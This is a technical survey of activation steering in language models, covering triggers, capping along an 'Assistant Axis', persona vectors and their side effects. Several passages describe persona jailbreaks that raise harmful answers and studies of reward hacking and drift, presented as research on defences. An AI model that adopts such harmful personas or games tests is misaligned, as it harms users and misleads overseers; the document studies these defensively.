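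When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty, they set the boundary using honest and dishonest answers about a failure the model was supposed to have committed. Tokens from neutral prompts, such as general knowledge questions, lay around or below the same boundary, and those below it triggered the steering falsely. Steer-to-Target-Projection moved these tokens all the way to the target, and the model's general capabilities suffered. The mirror method used the same boundary but preserved capabilities better, presumably because it barely moves a token that is just below the boundary, so a false trigger there does less harm.

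Even an accurate trigger will mostly fire by mistake if drift is rare. Suppose that 10 turns in 1,000 need correction, and that a trigger catches 90% of them but also fires on 5% of the others. It will steer 9 turns that need it and about 50 that don't. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Combining triggers also trades misses against false alarms. If two independent triggers each miss 20% of drifted turns and fire falsely on 5% of normal ones, steering when either fires reduces misses to 4% but raises false alarms to almost 10%. Steering only when both fire reduces false alarms to 0.25% but raises misses to 36%. Triggers that use similar evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so combining them would help less.

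If a trigger stays on once it has fired, a single false alarm turns conditional steering into additive steering for the rest of the conversation. A trigger that fires falsely on 1% of turns would do this in about 40% of 50-turn conversations. A trigger that resets avoids this, but it can switch on and off between turns, and the model's manner may change abruptly each time.

A resetting trigger also needs a rule for whether it measures projections before or after steering. Suppose a fifth turn in the example has a projection of 7 before steering. If the trigger uses the unsteered projections of the last two turns, 2 and 7, their mean is 4.5 and steering continues. If it uses the steered value of 6 for the fourth turn, the mean is 6.5 and steering stops. In the second case, steering itself has raised the mean, so the trigger fails to detect that the model still needs steering. A thermostat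 handles a similar problem by switching on at one temperature and off at a higher one.

Timing causes further errors. The conditional rule in the example uses the projection of the current reply, which can't be measured until the model has written the reply. An operator would have to generate a draft, measure it and generate the reply again, or leave the fourth turn unsteered and steer only the fifth. Capping avoids this delay because it measures and corrects each token's activation as the model computes it.

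Averaging can also hide a brief departure. Meek and colleagues noticed that projections onto their hacking direction were especially volatile shortly before a model hacked a test, and considered whether the highest value in a stretch of text might predict hacking better than the mean. A trigger based on the mean of two whole turns would smooth out such spikes. It isn't known whether persona drift has them. The fall in the published conversations looked gradual, but Lu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in each turn, so their graphs could not have shown spikes within a turn.

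### How later layers respond

The formulas describe an activation immediately after the edit. Later layers add to that activation, and their additions can strengthen the correction, leave it unchanged or partly reverse it. A cap at one layer therefore bounds the projection only at that layer.

This matters when an operator steers at several layers. Suppose an activation starts with a projection of 2, there are three steered layers, and the model lowers the projection by 1 between each steered layer and the next. Adding 4 at each layer gives projections of 6, 9 and 12. Capping at 8 gives 8 every time, with corrections of 6, 1 and 1. Fixed additions accumulate across layers, whereas each cap corrects only the shortfall that remains. In real models, the direction and the threshold also change from layer to layer, so the arithmetic is less simple.

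Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that when only one layer is capped, later layers move the activation back toward the other character, using information from earlier in the conversation that the cap didn't change.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) analyze this kind of resistance in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* using control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system near a target. They show that common steering methods correspond to a proportional controller, which corrects in proportion to the error. Such controllers usually settle slightly off target when something keeps pushing against them, just as simple cruise control lets a car slow down a little on a long hill. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the disturbance from the layers settles at a constant value,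 steering also stays off target, by an amount proportional to the disturbance.

In both an untrained 150-layer model and Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary steering left part of the original error. Adding a term that accumulates past errors removed the remainder but overshot at first. A further term that responds to the error's rate of change reduced the overshoot.

The "error" in this analysis is the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues compute it before the model is used, so an added vector doesn't respond to what happens in a conversation. Their result is about how an average activation changes from layer to layer, and doesn't show that steering leaves a constant amount of drift from turn to turn.

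Steering many layers also makes it harder to identify the smallest correction. Cheng and Amo Alonso set out to minimize the total change across all the steered layers, but a full solution would have been too slow to compute while a model writes. They instead minimized the change at each layer separately, and acknowledge that this may not give the smallest total. Their method guarantees that an activation ends up within its limits, but they note that a guarantee about the text requires much stricter assumptions.

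### How an edit reaches later turns

Attention carries an edit to later tokens through keys and values, which the model computes for every token at each layer. A token's key helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to it, and its value is the information they receive from it. The model caches both to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token.

If an operator edits a token's activation after layer 20, its keys and values change from layer 21 upward, and the cache keeps the changed versions. Later tokens then take in some of the edit through attention before they are edited themselves. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025) warns that small changes can compound across layers and tokens until they damage the text. By the formulas, additive steering is more exposed to this than capping, because it adds the full vector however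 much has already arrived through attention, while capping adds only the remaining shortfall.

Experiments that edit only the cache confirm that stored changes can influence later text on their own. Belitsky and colleagues changed the keys and values of one token at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, and the model then reasoned in more explicit steps. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the values, using pairs of good and bad code examples. In Qwen3-8B, editing 12 of the 36 layers had as much effect as editing all of them. The researchers designed these edits to have a lasting influence, so ordinary steering may leave weaker traces.

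Turning steering off doesn't necessarily end its effects. If the system keeps its cache between turns, the edited keys and values remain. If it discards the cache and reprocesses the conversation without steering, they disappear. If it reprocesses the conversation with steering applied to every token, it also edits the activations for the user's messages and any replies the model wrote before steering began. Two operators using the same formula could therefore get different results in a long conversation.

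An edit can affect later replies through the text, whatever happens to the cache, because each reply depends on the earlier ones. A sensible third reply makes a sensible fourth more likely, but damage can also spread from one reply to the next. Herbster and colleagues found that models under fixed steering repeated themselves more, both within and between turns, than models under either boundary method.

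Steering can also affect the model's later position on the axis by changing the user's next message, which largely determines that position. A user who receives a calmer reply will often write something different. When Lu and colleagues tested capping on problem conversations, they replayed the original user messages word for word. This kept the comparison simple, but it removed whatever effect the capped replies would have had on a real user.

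The original table for the four-turn example assumes that steering one turn has no influence on the next. At the other extreme, the projection could start each turn at the previous turn's steered value and then fall by as much as it does without steering (3, then 4, then 3).

| Method, with full carry-over | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 16 |
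| Clamp to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Cap at 8 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Add 4 if the two-turn mean is below 6 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The total counts only what the operator adds or removes at each turn. Under full carry-over, adding 4 overshoots at the end instead of falling short, leaving the fourth turn 16 units above its unsteered value. The cap gives the same projections as before with less intervention, because the fourth turn starts from 8 and falls only to 5. The conditional method gets no benefit from carry-over here because it first acts on the last turn.

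Real conversations probably lie between the two tables. The dependence on the latest message suggests that direct carry-over is fairly weak, but that message depends on the earlier replies. A strength tuned on single replies could therefore be too weak or too strong after twenty turns. A cap has less of this problem, because it measures the projection again at every token.

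## Experiments with a fixed steering vector

Most experiments on activation steering have used a fixed vector. A single vector can change which character a model presents. Constant steering toward the assistant persona makes a model less likely to go along with harmful roles. But the same vector can help on one prompt and backfire on another, and its side effects usually grow with its strength. Almost all of these experiments used single prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about long conversations.

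### The first steering vectors

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition, a method that builds each steering vector from just two prompts. For example, they subtracted a model's activations on "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the scaled difference to the activations near the start of a new prompt. The model had completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but wrote a declaration of love when the vector was added.

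A steering vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2 XL completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90% at the best layer, and it barely changed answers to factual questions. In a test with longer text, Llama 3 8B had to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. Steering raised its success rate from 42% to 67%, but it also more than doubled a measure of disfluency and made the continuations less relevant to the reviews.

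Panickssery and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition, a steering method that uses hundreds of prompt pairs, on seven behaviors in Llama 2. In the 13B model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes from developers) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector failed to raise the probability of the sycophantic answer, which went from 0.63 to 0.60.

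Steering that worked on multiple-choice questions did not always work on open-ended ones. The refusal vector changed which answer letters the 7B model chose, but the model's open-ended replies scored about 4.6 out of 10 for refusal whether the researchers added the vector, subtracted it or left it out.

Panickssery and colleagues also tested general knowledge with a version of MMLU that had two possible answers per question. The unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered models ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. The lowest score came from subtracting the hallucination vector. The researchers considered the effect of steering minimal, but guessing would score 0.5, so the drop to 0.57 removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing. Some of that drop may reflect lost confidence rather than lost knowledge, because the score is an average probability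 and not a count of correct answers.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the same subtraction to character traits and automated it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, from which it generates the contrasting responses. Researchers can use the resulting persona vectors to monitor a trait as well as to change it. Chen and colleagues focused on undesirable traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

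Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, ran the same extraction code on Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted the sycophancy or hallucination vector at one layer while the model wrote, and raised the strength from 0 to 3 in small steps. The unsteered models scored between 4% and 34% for these traits. At full strength, five of the six combinations of model and trait scored below 6% for the trait and above 89% for coherence. The exception was hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40%, so a low trait score there would not mean that the text had improved.

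Persona vectors work better for some traits than others. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and added each one at strengths up to 2.5. They classed a trait as natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness and collaboration, were natural in both models. At full strength, steering raised these traits by an average of 3.8 points in Qwen and 2.4 in gpt-oss, compared with 21.4 and 11.3 for general traits like sarcasm. The largest gains were in traits that the models normally avoid, including hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

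The model already shows most of the assistant's traits, so a vector for them will appear to do little on a fresh prompt, partly because a score of 90 out of 100 can't rise by more than 10. The same vector might do much more after the model has drifted from the assistant persona, but a test on fresh prompts can't detect that.

An operator might also want to correct several traits at once. Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at a time to Qwen, testing all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. In some pairs, the vectors interfered with each other so much that both traits ended more than 20 points below the level each reached alone. This never happened when one of the two was a natural trait.

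Automatic extraction also works only if the model will produce examples of the trait. gpt-oss refused to produce any examples of evil, so there were no activations from evil responses to subtract from. However, a vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the model worked on the original.

### Adding the vector during training

Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which uses the vector during fine-tuning. To keep a model from learning sycophancy, for example, the developer adds the sycophancy vector while the model trains on sycophantic examples. Because the vector already makes the model more sycophantic, training changes the parameters less to fit the examples. The developer then removes the vector, and the finished model should be less sycophantic than if it had been trained without it.

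A model trained with preventative steering runs without any edit to its activations, so no fixed vector disturbs its other answers. The main evidence that the method does less harm to the model's other abilities came from MMLU. According to Tang and colleagues, Chen and Andy Arditi recommended it in a September 2025 follow-up because it preserved MMLU scores.

Tang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their three models on examples of each trait. Without steering, the training raised trait scores to between 89% and 100%. With the vector at a strength of 3 during training, Llama's sycophancy ended at 28%, but the other five scores ended between 60% and 95%. Coherence held steady and MMLU varied by no more than 2.1 points as the strength changed, so preventative steering did little damage by these measures. However, it usually left most of the trait in place. It also changed how often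 the models refused harmful requests, which neither measure tracks.

These results don't show that steering during training reduces a model's general capability less than steering while the model runs. Tang and colleagues measured MMLU only for the training version. The trait scores aren't comparable either, because run-time steering was applied to the original models, in which the traits were weak, while preventative steering was applied during training that otherwise made the traits very strong. They also ran each setting only once.

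Preventative steering limits what a model picks up from new training data, whereas persona drift occurs during a conversation, while the model's parameters stay the same. Lu and colleagues suggest exploring preventative steering as an alternative way to stabilize the assistant, but it isn't obvious how it would remove a tendency to drift that the model already has. The method in *VSPO* (2026) may be a better fit. It uses steering to vary a model's responses during reinforcement learning and aims to make the desired behavior last without the vector.

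### Constant steering along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues tested a fixed vector on the assistant persona itself. They added the Assistant Axis, or its reverse, to the activations at every token in a middle layer of each of their three models (Gemma, Qwen and Llama). They scaled the vector in proportion to the average size of that layer's activations in ordinary chats.

The first experiment steered the models away from the assistant. It used 50 roles that resemble the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, because an unsteered model usually takes on such a role while still calling itself an AI. Each role had four system prompts and five questions like "Who are you?", for 1,000 combinations in total. Another language model judged whether each answer came from the assistant, a human character, a nonhuman character or a mystical one.

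As steering away from the assistant grew stronger, all three models gave up the assistant's identity more often, but they replaced it with different characters. Qwen tended to adopt human characters. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but under steering it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman characters, and Llama adopted both kinds about equally often. At extreme strengths, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose. The character that replaces the assistant therefore depends on the model and the steering strength.

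The second experiment steered the models toward the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues took 1,100 pairs of a system prompt and a question from a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. These jailbreaks assign the model a persona willing to help with something harmful. The models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked the harmful questions alone, and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona.

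Steering toward the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the steered models usually engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, one prompt told Llama to be an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. Llama suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators with it. The judge's labels matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200 answers.

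This is stronger evidence than the correlation between projection and harm described earlier. The instruction stayed the same and only the vector changed, so movement along the axis must itself have affected the answers. But the models were responding to an assigned persona on a single turn, and the result may not extend to a persona that emerges gradually over fifteen turns.

The side effects of steering with a fixed vector along this axis are mostly unknown. Lu and colleagues tested how capping affected mathematics, knowledge and other abilities, so their results don't measure how much a fixed vector would impair those abilities.

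In experiments on base models, which have had no post-training, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B completed sentences such as "I would describe myself as" while being steered toward the assistant. The steering made both describe themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Llama also described itself less often as creative, curious or open-minded, and Gemma less often as energetic or enthusiastic. If chat models react the same way, constant steering could make the assistant a duller partner for a novelist even in a conversation with no drift.

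### How often a vector backfires

A steering vector's average effect can differ greatly from its effect on individual prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B and tested it on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured how the gap between the two answers' scores changed as the steering strength increased from −1.5 to 1.5. The effect varied widely within every set, and in several sets steering changed the gap in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions.

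The format of the questions accounted for some of this. Tan and colleagues balanced their data so that the desired answer was A as often as B, but some vectors still worked much better when the desired answer was one particular letter.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues repeated the test on 36 sets with Llama 2 7B in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). About a third of all questions moved in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. A question counts as moving in the wrong direction if the gap shrinks at all, even when the model's answer stays the same. A useless vector would move about half of the questions the wrong way by chance, so a share of 50% could mean the vector had no effect. But Tan and colleagues found that the questions in some sets formed two separate clusters, one of which responded in reverse. Random noise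 around zero wouldn't normally produce that.

Braun and colleagues found that they could partly predict which vectors would work. Vectors worked better when they were averages of differences that pointed in similar directions. If two pairs differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the pairs instead differ by (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, because neither pair differs mainly in that direction. Vectors also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answers overlapped less along the steering direction.

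The researchers worded the training prompts in seven styles. The resulting vectors for the same behavior had similarities as low as 0.07, but their average effects were about the same. In a longer treatment, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a model's representation of a behavior is too complex to approximate with a single direction. This is a particular concern for something as broad as the assistant persona, which Lu and colleagues doubt is entirely linear.

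A vector can also be weaker if its training examples come mostly from similar topics. When Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics, the score for a simple averaged vector fell by 46% compared with balanced examples. This score combined expression of the concept with fluency and relevance. The score for their own method, which keeps only directions in which the target concept varies more than other concepts do, fell by 12%. A persona vector built mostly from conversations about code might similarly be weaker in conversations about grief.

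The reliability studies by Tan, Braun and their colleagues used old models and measured only which answer the model chose, but steering is also unreliable in free text from newer models. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* extracted vectors for 67 behaviors and kept only those that reliably changed their target behavior. That left 52 in each of two Gemma 3 models and 47 in Qwen2.5 7B, so 22% of the vectors failed in each Gemma model and 30% failed in Qwen.

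### Strength and side effects

There is no standard way to choose the strength of a vector, and engineers currently tune it case by case, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes. The same strength can have different results on different prompts, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. Results also differ between models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that post-training weakened the effect of persona vectors less in Apertus 8B than in OLMo-3.

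*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measures how steering one behavior changes others. For each vector, the researchers found the range of strengths at which the text stayed intact, then generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths within that range. A separate model scored every answer for all 67 behaviors. Steering one behavior significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points. The side effects therefore came from the particular directions rather than from disturbing the model in general.

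A single pattern, ranging from terser answers to more elaborate ones with more explanation and initiative, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these side effects. Adding an assistant vector to every conversation will therefore probably make replies somewhat terser or more elaborate, even on routine tasks such as spreadsheet questions.

Overlap between directions predicted side effects poorly, although it is the usual explanation for them. Measures of similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. The effects were also often asymmetric, whereas the overlap between two directions is the same whichever one the operator steers. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Low overlap between an assistant vector and a creativity vector, for example,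 is therefore not enough to show that steering with the assistant vector will leave creativity unchanged.

Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and that these gains vanished or became losses when they reversed the vector. This again suggests that the vector's direction determines the effect.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) warns that strong persona steering can make text incoherent without much change in MMLU or in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This is plausible for MMLU because the test is multiple-choice, and a model can choose the right letter and still be unable to write a good paragraph. The early reassurances about general knowledge, and the recommendation of preventative steering, rest largely on such scores. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests steering only a few attention heads that govern style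 instead of the whole residual stream, which controlled the persona with much less loss of coherence.

### From short prompts to long conversations

Researchers usually build and tune a vector on short prompts, where the model is close to its default state, but in a long conversation the vector has to work after the model's behavior has changed. Tan and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by extracting vectors under neutral prompts and applying them under instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behavior. The vectors often still worked, but less well on average, particularly in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. Because drift changes the model's behavior, an assistant vector may be least reliable when an operator most needs it.

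Steering can also keep its effect in a new setting while the quality of the text drops. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B in English and four other languages, using vectors made by subtracting one average activation from another. Each reply received two scores from 0 to 2, one for showing the intended concept and one for fluency.

| Change from the unsteered model | English | Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish |
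|---|---|---|
| Subtracted averages: concept | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Subtracted averages: fluency | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Written prompt: concept | +0.96 | +1.03 |
| Written prompt: fluency | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The vectors had the same effect on the intended trait in the other languages but did more than twice as much damage to fluency. An operator who monitored only that trait would have missed the damage. This shows how much a test in one setting can understate the damage in another, although switching languages is not the same as reaching the fifteenth turn of a conversation.

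It is less clear whether the effects of constant steering compound over a long text, as Belitsky and colleagues warn. *VERS* (2026) reports evidence against this from single long answers by reasoning models. It adds a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer to reduce expressions of doubt. The vector removed 99% to 100% of the detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph, and repetition decreased. The edited states in the cache had very little effect on later tokens. This is encouraging, but a persona vector that acts on every token makes thousands of edits in an answer of that length. These answers also contained no new user messages, which are the main influence on a model's position on the Assistant Axis.

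A long conversation also gives a vector more chances to fail. If it backfired on 3% of messages, independently, a 20-turn conversation would have a 46% chance of at least one failure. At a rate of one third, at least one failure would be almost certain. In practice, failures would probably cluster, because messages in the same conversation resemble each other. A vector that backfires on emotional disclosures might work throughout a programmer's conversation but fail repeatedly for someone in distress, and an average over short, mixed prompts would not show this difference.

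## Experiments with clamping and capping

Researchers clamped single features of language models well before Lu and colleagues capped activations along the Assistant Axis. Clamping could keep a model on one subject or make it refuse more often, but it tended to worsen replies to unrelated requests. Capping did better in its first tests, roughly halving harmful answers to prompts that assign a harmful persona, with no measurable loss of ability. However, Lu and colleagues didn't run the same ability tests with a fixed vector, so it is unclear how much of this success comes from the cap rather than a good choice of direction.

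### Clamping learned features

Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder to find features to clamp. This small network rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. Ideally, each number represents one concept. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), researchers look for numbers that rise on text about a topic, hold one of them at a chosen value, and pass the rebuilt activation to the next part of the model.

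In May 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a public version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature described earlier turned up. Anthropic had found millions of features in this model and could raise or lower their strength. Willison (2024) noted in *Golden Gate Claude* that the model was likely to mention the bridge whatever the question. When he asked for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was Golden Gate. This was an extreme case, but it showed that clamping one feature can affect responses to unrelated requests.

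In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* reported a more practical test, in which researchers turned 29 features related to social bias up and down and looked for changes in the model's output. In one example from the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024), the model had to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, three of its first four completions called the nurse "she". *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, a short summary of the study, reports that steering sometimes had off-target effects, but that a neutrality feature reduced bias on nine social dimensions without harming the quality of the text.

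*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that clamping refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made the model refuse more safe prompts and score lower on factual recall and reasoning.

One possible reason is that clamping makes the largest changes on requests that need none. Suppose a refusal feature has a value of 9 on a dangerous request and 0 on a question about cooking pasta. Clamping it to 10 changes the value by 1 on the dangerous request and by 10 on the pasta question. A lower limit of 10 would do the same. A lower limit makes small changes to ordinary replies only when they already lie near or above it. Ordinary replies are close to the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, so the persona is a better candidate for this kind of limit than refusal.

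Rebuilding the activation may also do some damage, because a sparse autoencoder doesn't reproduce its input perfectly. A model that runs on rebuilt activations can behave a little differently even when nothing is clamped. Capping avoids this problem because it works directly on the original activation.

### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, Lu and colleagues reused the 912,000 answers they had collected when mapping the personas. They computed the distribution of the answers' projections and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds. The 25th gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving ability. It was also close to the default assistant's average projection, which made it a natural threshold.

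How strict this setting is depends on which end the percentiles are counted from. Most of the samples were role-play, so the default assistant should have a higher projection than most of them, and its average should be well above the 25th percentile. Lu and colleagues also describe the 1st percentile as a stricter cap than the 25th, although a lower limit at the bottom of the distribution would rarely apply. Both statements make sense if the researchers counted from the assistant end. About three quarters of the calibration samples would then lie below the threshold, making the cap fairly strict. Counting from the other end would give a much looser cap that affected only the least assistant-like quarter.

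A percentile also depends on the mix of samples. If the researchers had added another hundred roles like ghost and pirate, the 25th percentile would have moved even though the assistant was the same. Basing the threshold on the assistant's own projections would avoid this.

### Choosing the layers

Lu and colleagues capped blocks of neighboring layers. In Qwen, they tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 layers, moving the center of the block two layers at a time. In Llama, they tried blocks of 8, 16 and 24 layers, moving the center four layers at a time. The best block was layers 46 to 53 out of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 out of 80 in Llama. They report no capping results for Gemma, their third model.

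Both blocks begin about 70% of the way through the model, well after the middle layer where the same team had added a fixed vector. The team's graphs of capped conversations show projections at the middle layer, layer 32. A cap at layer 46 can't directly change anything there, for the current token or later ones, because information in a transformer only moves upward through the layers. It can affect layer 32 only by changing the words the model writes, which the model then processes starting from the first layer. If the middle-layer projection stays high in a capped conversation, the cap must have changed the text, and the graph isn't just showing the limit the researchers imposed.

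### Harmful requests and ability tests

The researchers ran two kinds of test on each setting, applying the cap at every token. To test for harmful answers, they used 1,100 persona jailbreaks from the collection described earlier, which covers 44 categories of harm, and had a second model, DeepSeek-V3, judge the answers.

They measured ability with four benchmarks: 541 problems from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly; 1,400 from MMLU Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test; 1,000 from GSM8k, which tests mathematics; and 171 from EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that a cap might weaken a model's softer skills.

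They then expressed each result as a percentage change from the uncapped model, added up the changes on the four benchmarks, and plotted the total against the reduction in harm. This let them discard any setting that another one beat on both measures. The total can hide a loss on one benchmark, though, because a 3% loss on emotional intelligence and a 3% gain in mathematics cancel out.

*Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a news summary of the research, gives some of the scores for the chosen settings.

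| Test | Model | Without cap | With cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to persona jailbreaks | Qwen 3 32B | 83% | 41% |
| Harmful answers to persona jailbreaks | Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% |
| GSM8k | Qwen 3 32B | 81% | 83% |
| EQ-Bench | Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 84.1% |

According to the same summary, the capped models kept their original level on all four benchmarks and occasionally did better.

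Lu and colleagues describe the fall in harmful answers as nearly 60%, but Anthropic puts it at roughly 50%. The rates in the table imply 51% for Qwen and 49% for Llama, so the lower figure is better to quote. Either reduction is large for a method that doesn't change the model's parameters, but the method is far from a complete defense. Without a jailbreak, the models answered the same kinds of questions harmfully less than 5% of the time, so the cap removed only about half of the harmful answers that the persona had added.

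The small gains in ability probably mean very little, because a difference of two points on 1,000 mathematics problems could easily be chance. In a related experiment, switching to a faster software library for running the models was enough to lower scores by 2% to 3%.

A more serious weakness is that the team apparently chose the best setting and measured its success on the same prompts. With dozens of settings to choose from, the best one's results are probably partly luck. Luck can't explain a halving of harmful answers, but it could hide a loss of a point or two on the benchmarks. The team did check the chosen settings on separate conversations, but only for harm, not for general ability. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a stricter procedure for fixed vectors, choosing a layer and a strength on one set of tests, freezing them, and then measuring both the target behavior and general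 ability on new tests.

### Capping along a different direction

Lu and colleagues also capped the first principal component of their role vectors, which is similar to the Assistant Axis, but this cap was less effective against the jailbreaks in both models. The best settings also differed. Qwen needed the stricter 1st-percentile threshold and slightly earlier layers, and most of the good settings for Llama also used earlier layers. These runs used the faster library, so their benchmark scores aren't directly comparable with the main experiment's.

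The two directions had reduced harmful answers by similar amounts when the researchers added a fixed vector instead of capping. Capping may be more sensitive to a slightly wrong direction because it also uses the direction to measure drift. Suppose the wrong direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the right one. Adding 10 units along the wrong direction moves an activation 7 units along the right one, and adding about 14 units instead gives the full 10. A cap along the wrong direction would correct some activations that hadn't drifted and miss some that had, and changing the threshold would reduce one error only by increasing the other. This explanation is a guess, since the two experiments also steered different layers.

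### Later uses of the method

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reused the cap on Qwen 3 32B in the conversation where a user becomes convinced that the model is conscious. Unlike the original experiment, it applied the cap only while the model was writing, not while it was processing the user's messages. The capped model's replies still stayed near the assistant end, while the uncapped model's replies drifted away.

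The projections during the user's messages were about the same with and without the cap. The researchers conclude that the model uses the axis to represent the user while it reads, and returns to its own persona when it writes. If that is right, capping every token also changes the model's representation of the user, which may be unrelated to drift. This result comes from one conversation with one model, so it supports testing the narrower cap more than adopting it.

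*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) adapts capping to a different problem, the incoherence that strong steering can cause. Its cap pulls an activation back toward a direction for coherent English whenever the cosine similarity between them falls below a limit. The researchers set this limit at the midpoint between the tails of two groups of similarities, those measured when the model described a concept in coherent English and those measured when it acted the concept out. Unlike a percentile of pooled samples, this midpoint doesn't depend on how many examples each group contains.

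A similar safeguard could be useful for personas. An operator could add an assistant vector and cap a second direction to protect the quality of the text.

Meek and colleagues applied capping to reward hacking in Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model that reasons at length before it acts. They found the directions in programming tasks and tested them on ordinary written requests. The directions still worked, but the activations had a different distribution, so the researchers set aside 91 of the 400 examples to choose new strengths and thresholds. A cap can therefore need recalibration when the subject changes, even if the direction still works.

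### Objections to the threshold and the axis

Yoo and colleagues found the same problem across languages: an English threshold would raise Qwen's normal activations in 30 other languages. They also extracted a separate axis in each language. In English, 30 roles and 50 questions were enough to produce an axis with a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one. The axes in other languages had similarities to the English one ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate extractions of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so most of the difference between the Swahili and English axes is probably real.

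A steering experiment in the same paper makes the difference in direction between languages' axes look less serious. The experiment combined a well-known persona jailbreak with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages and added a fixed vector. Steering toward the assistant lowered the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%. At a low strength, an axis from the same language as the request did better than the English axis by 1.8 percentage points, and at high strengths the two were about equally effective. A fixed English vector therefore seems to work reasonably well in other languages.

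That is less reassuring for capping, because capping also needs the right threshold. Yoo and colleagues suggest that developers may have to calibrate the threshold separately for each language. They didn't test capping, so their results don't show whether the unnecessary corrections would make Swahili answers worse, safer or both. They also relied on machine translation without human checks, although that wouldn't obviously produce such a regular pattern across languages.

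The Chinese axis has a similarity of only 0.62 to the English axis, the lowest of any language with plenty of training text. Yet the default assistant lies closer to the assistant end of the English axis in Chinese than in any other foreign language. An engineer who checked only the default's position would miss the difference in direction and conclude that the English cap was nearly right for Chinese.

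Another objection is that a single axis cannot fully describe a character. Danilov and colleagues built a similar axis in their study of personas but used it only for measurement, "not as a canonical or unique" direction for the assistant. They found that steering individual features linked to narrative moved the model along this axis. In their view, playing a character may partly use the same mechanisms as telling a story. Capping such an axis could therefore restrict storytelling as well as unwanted personas.

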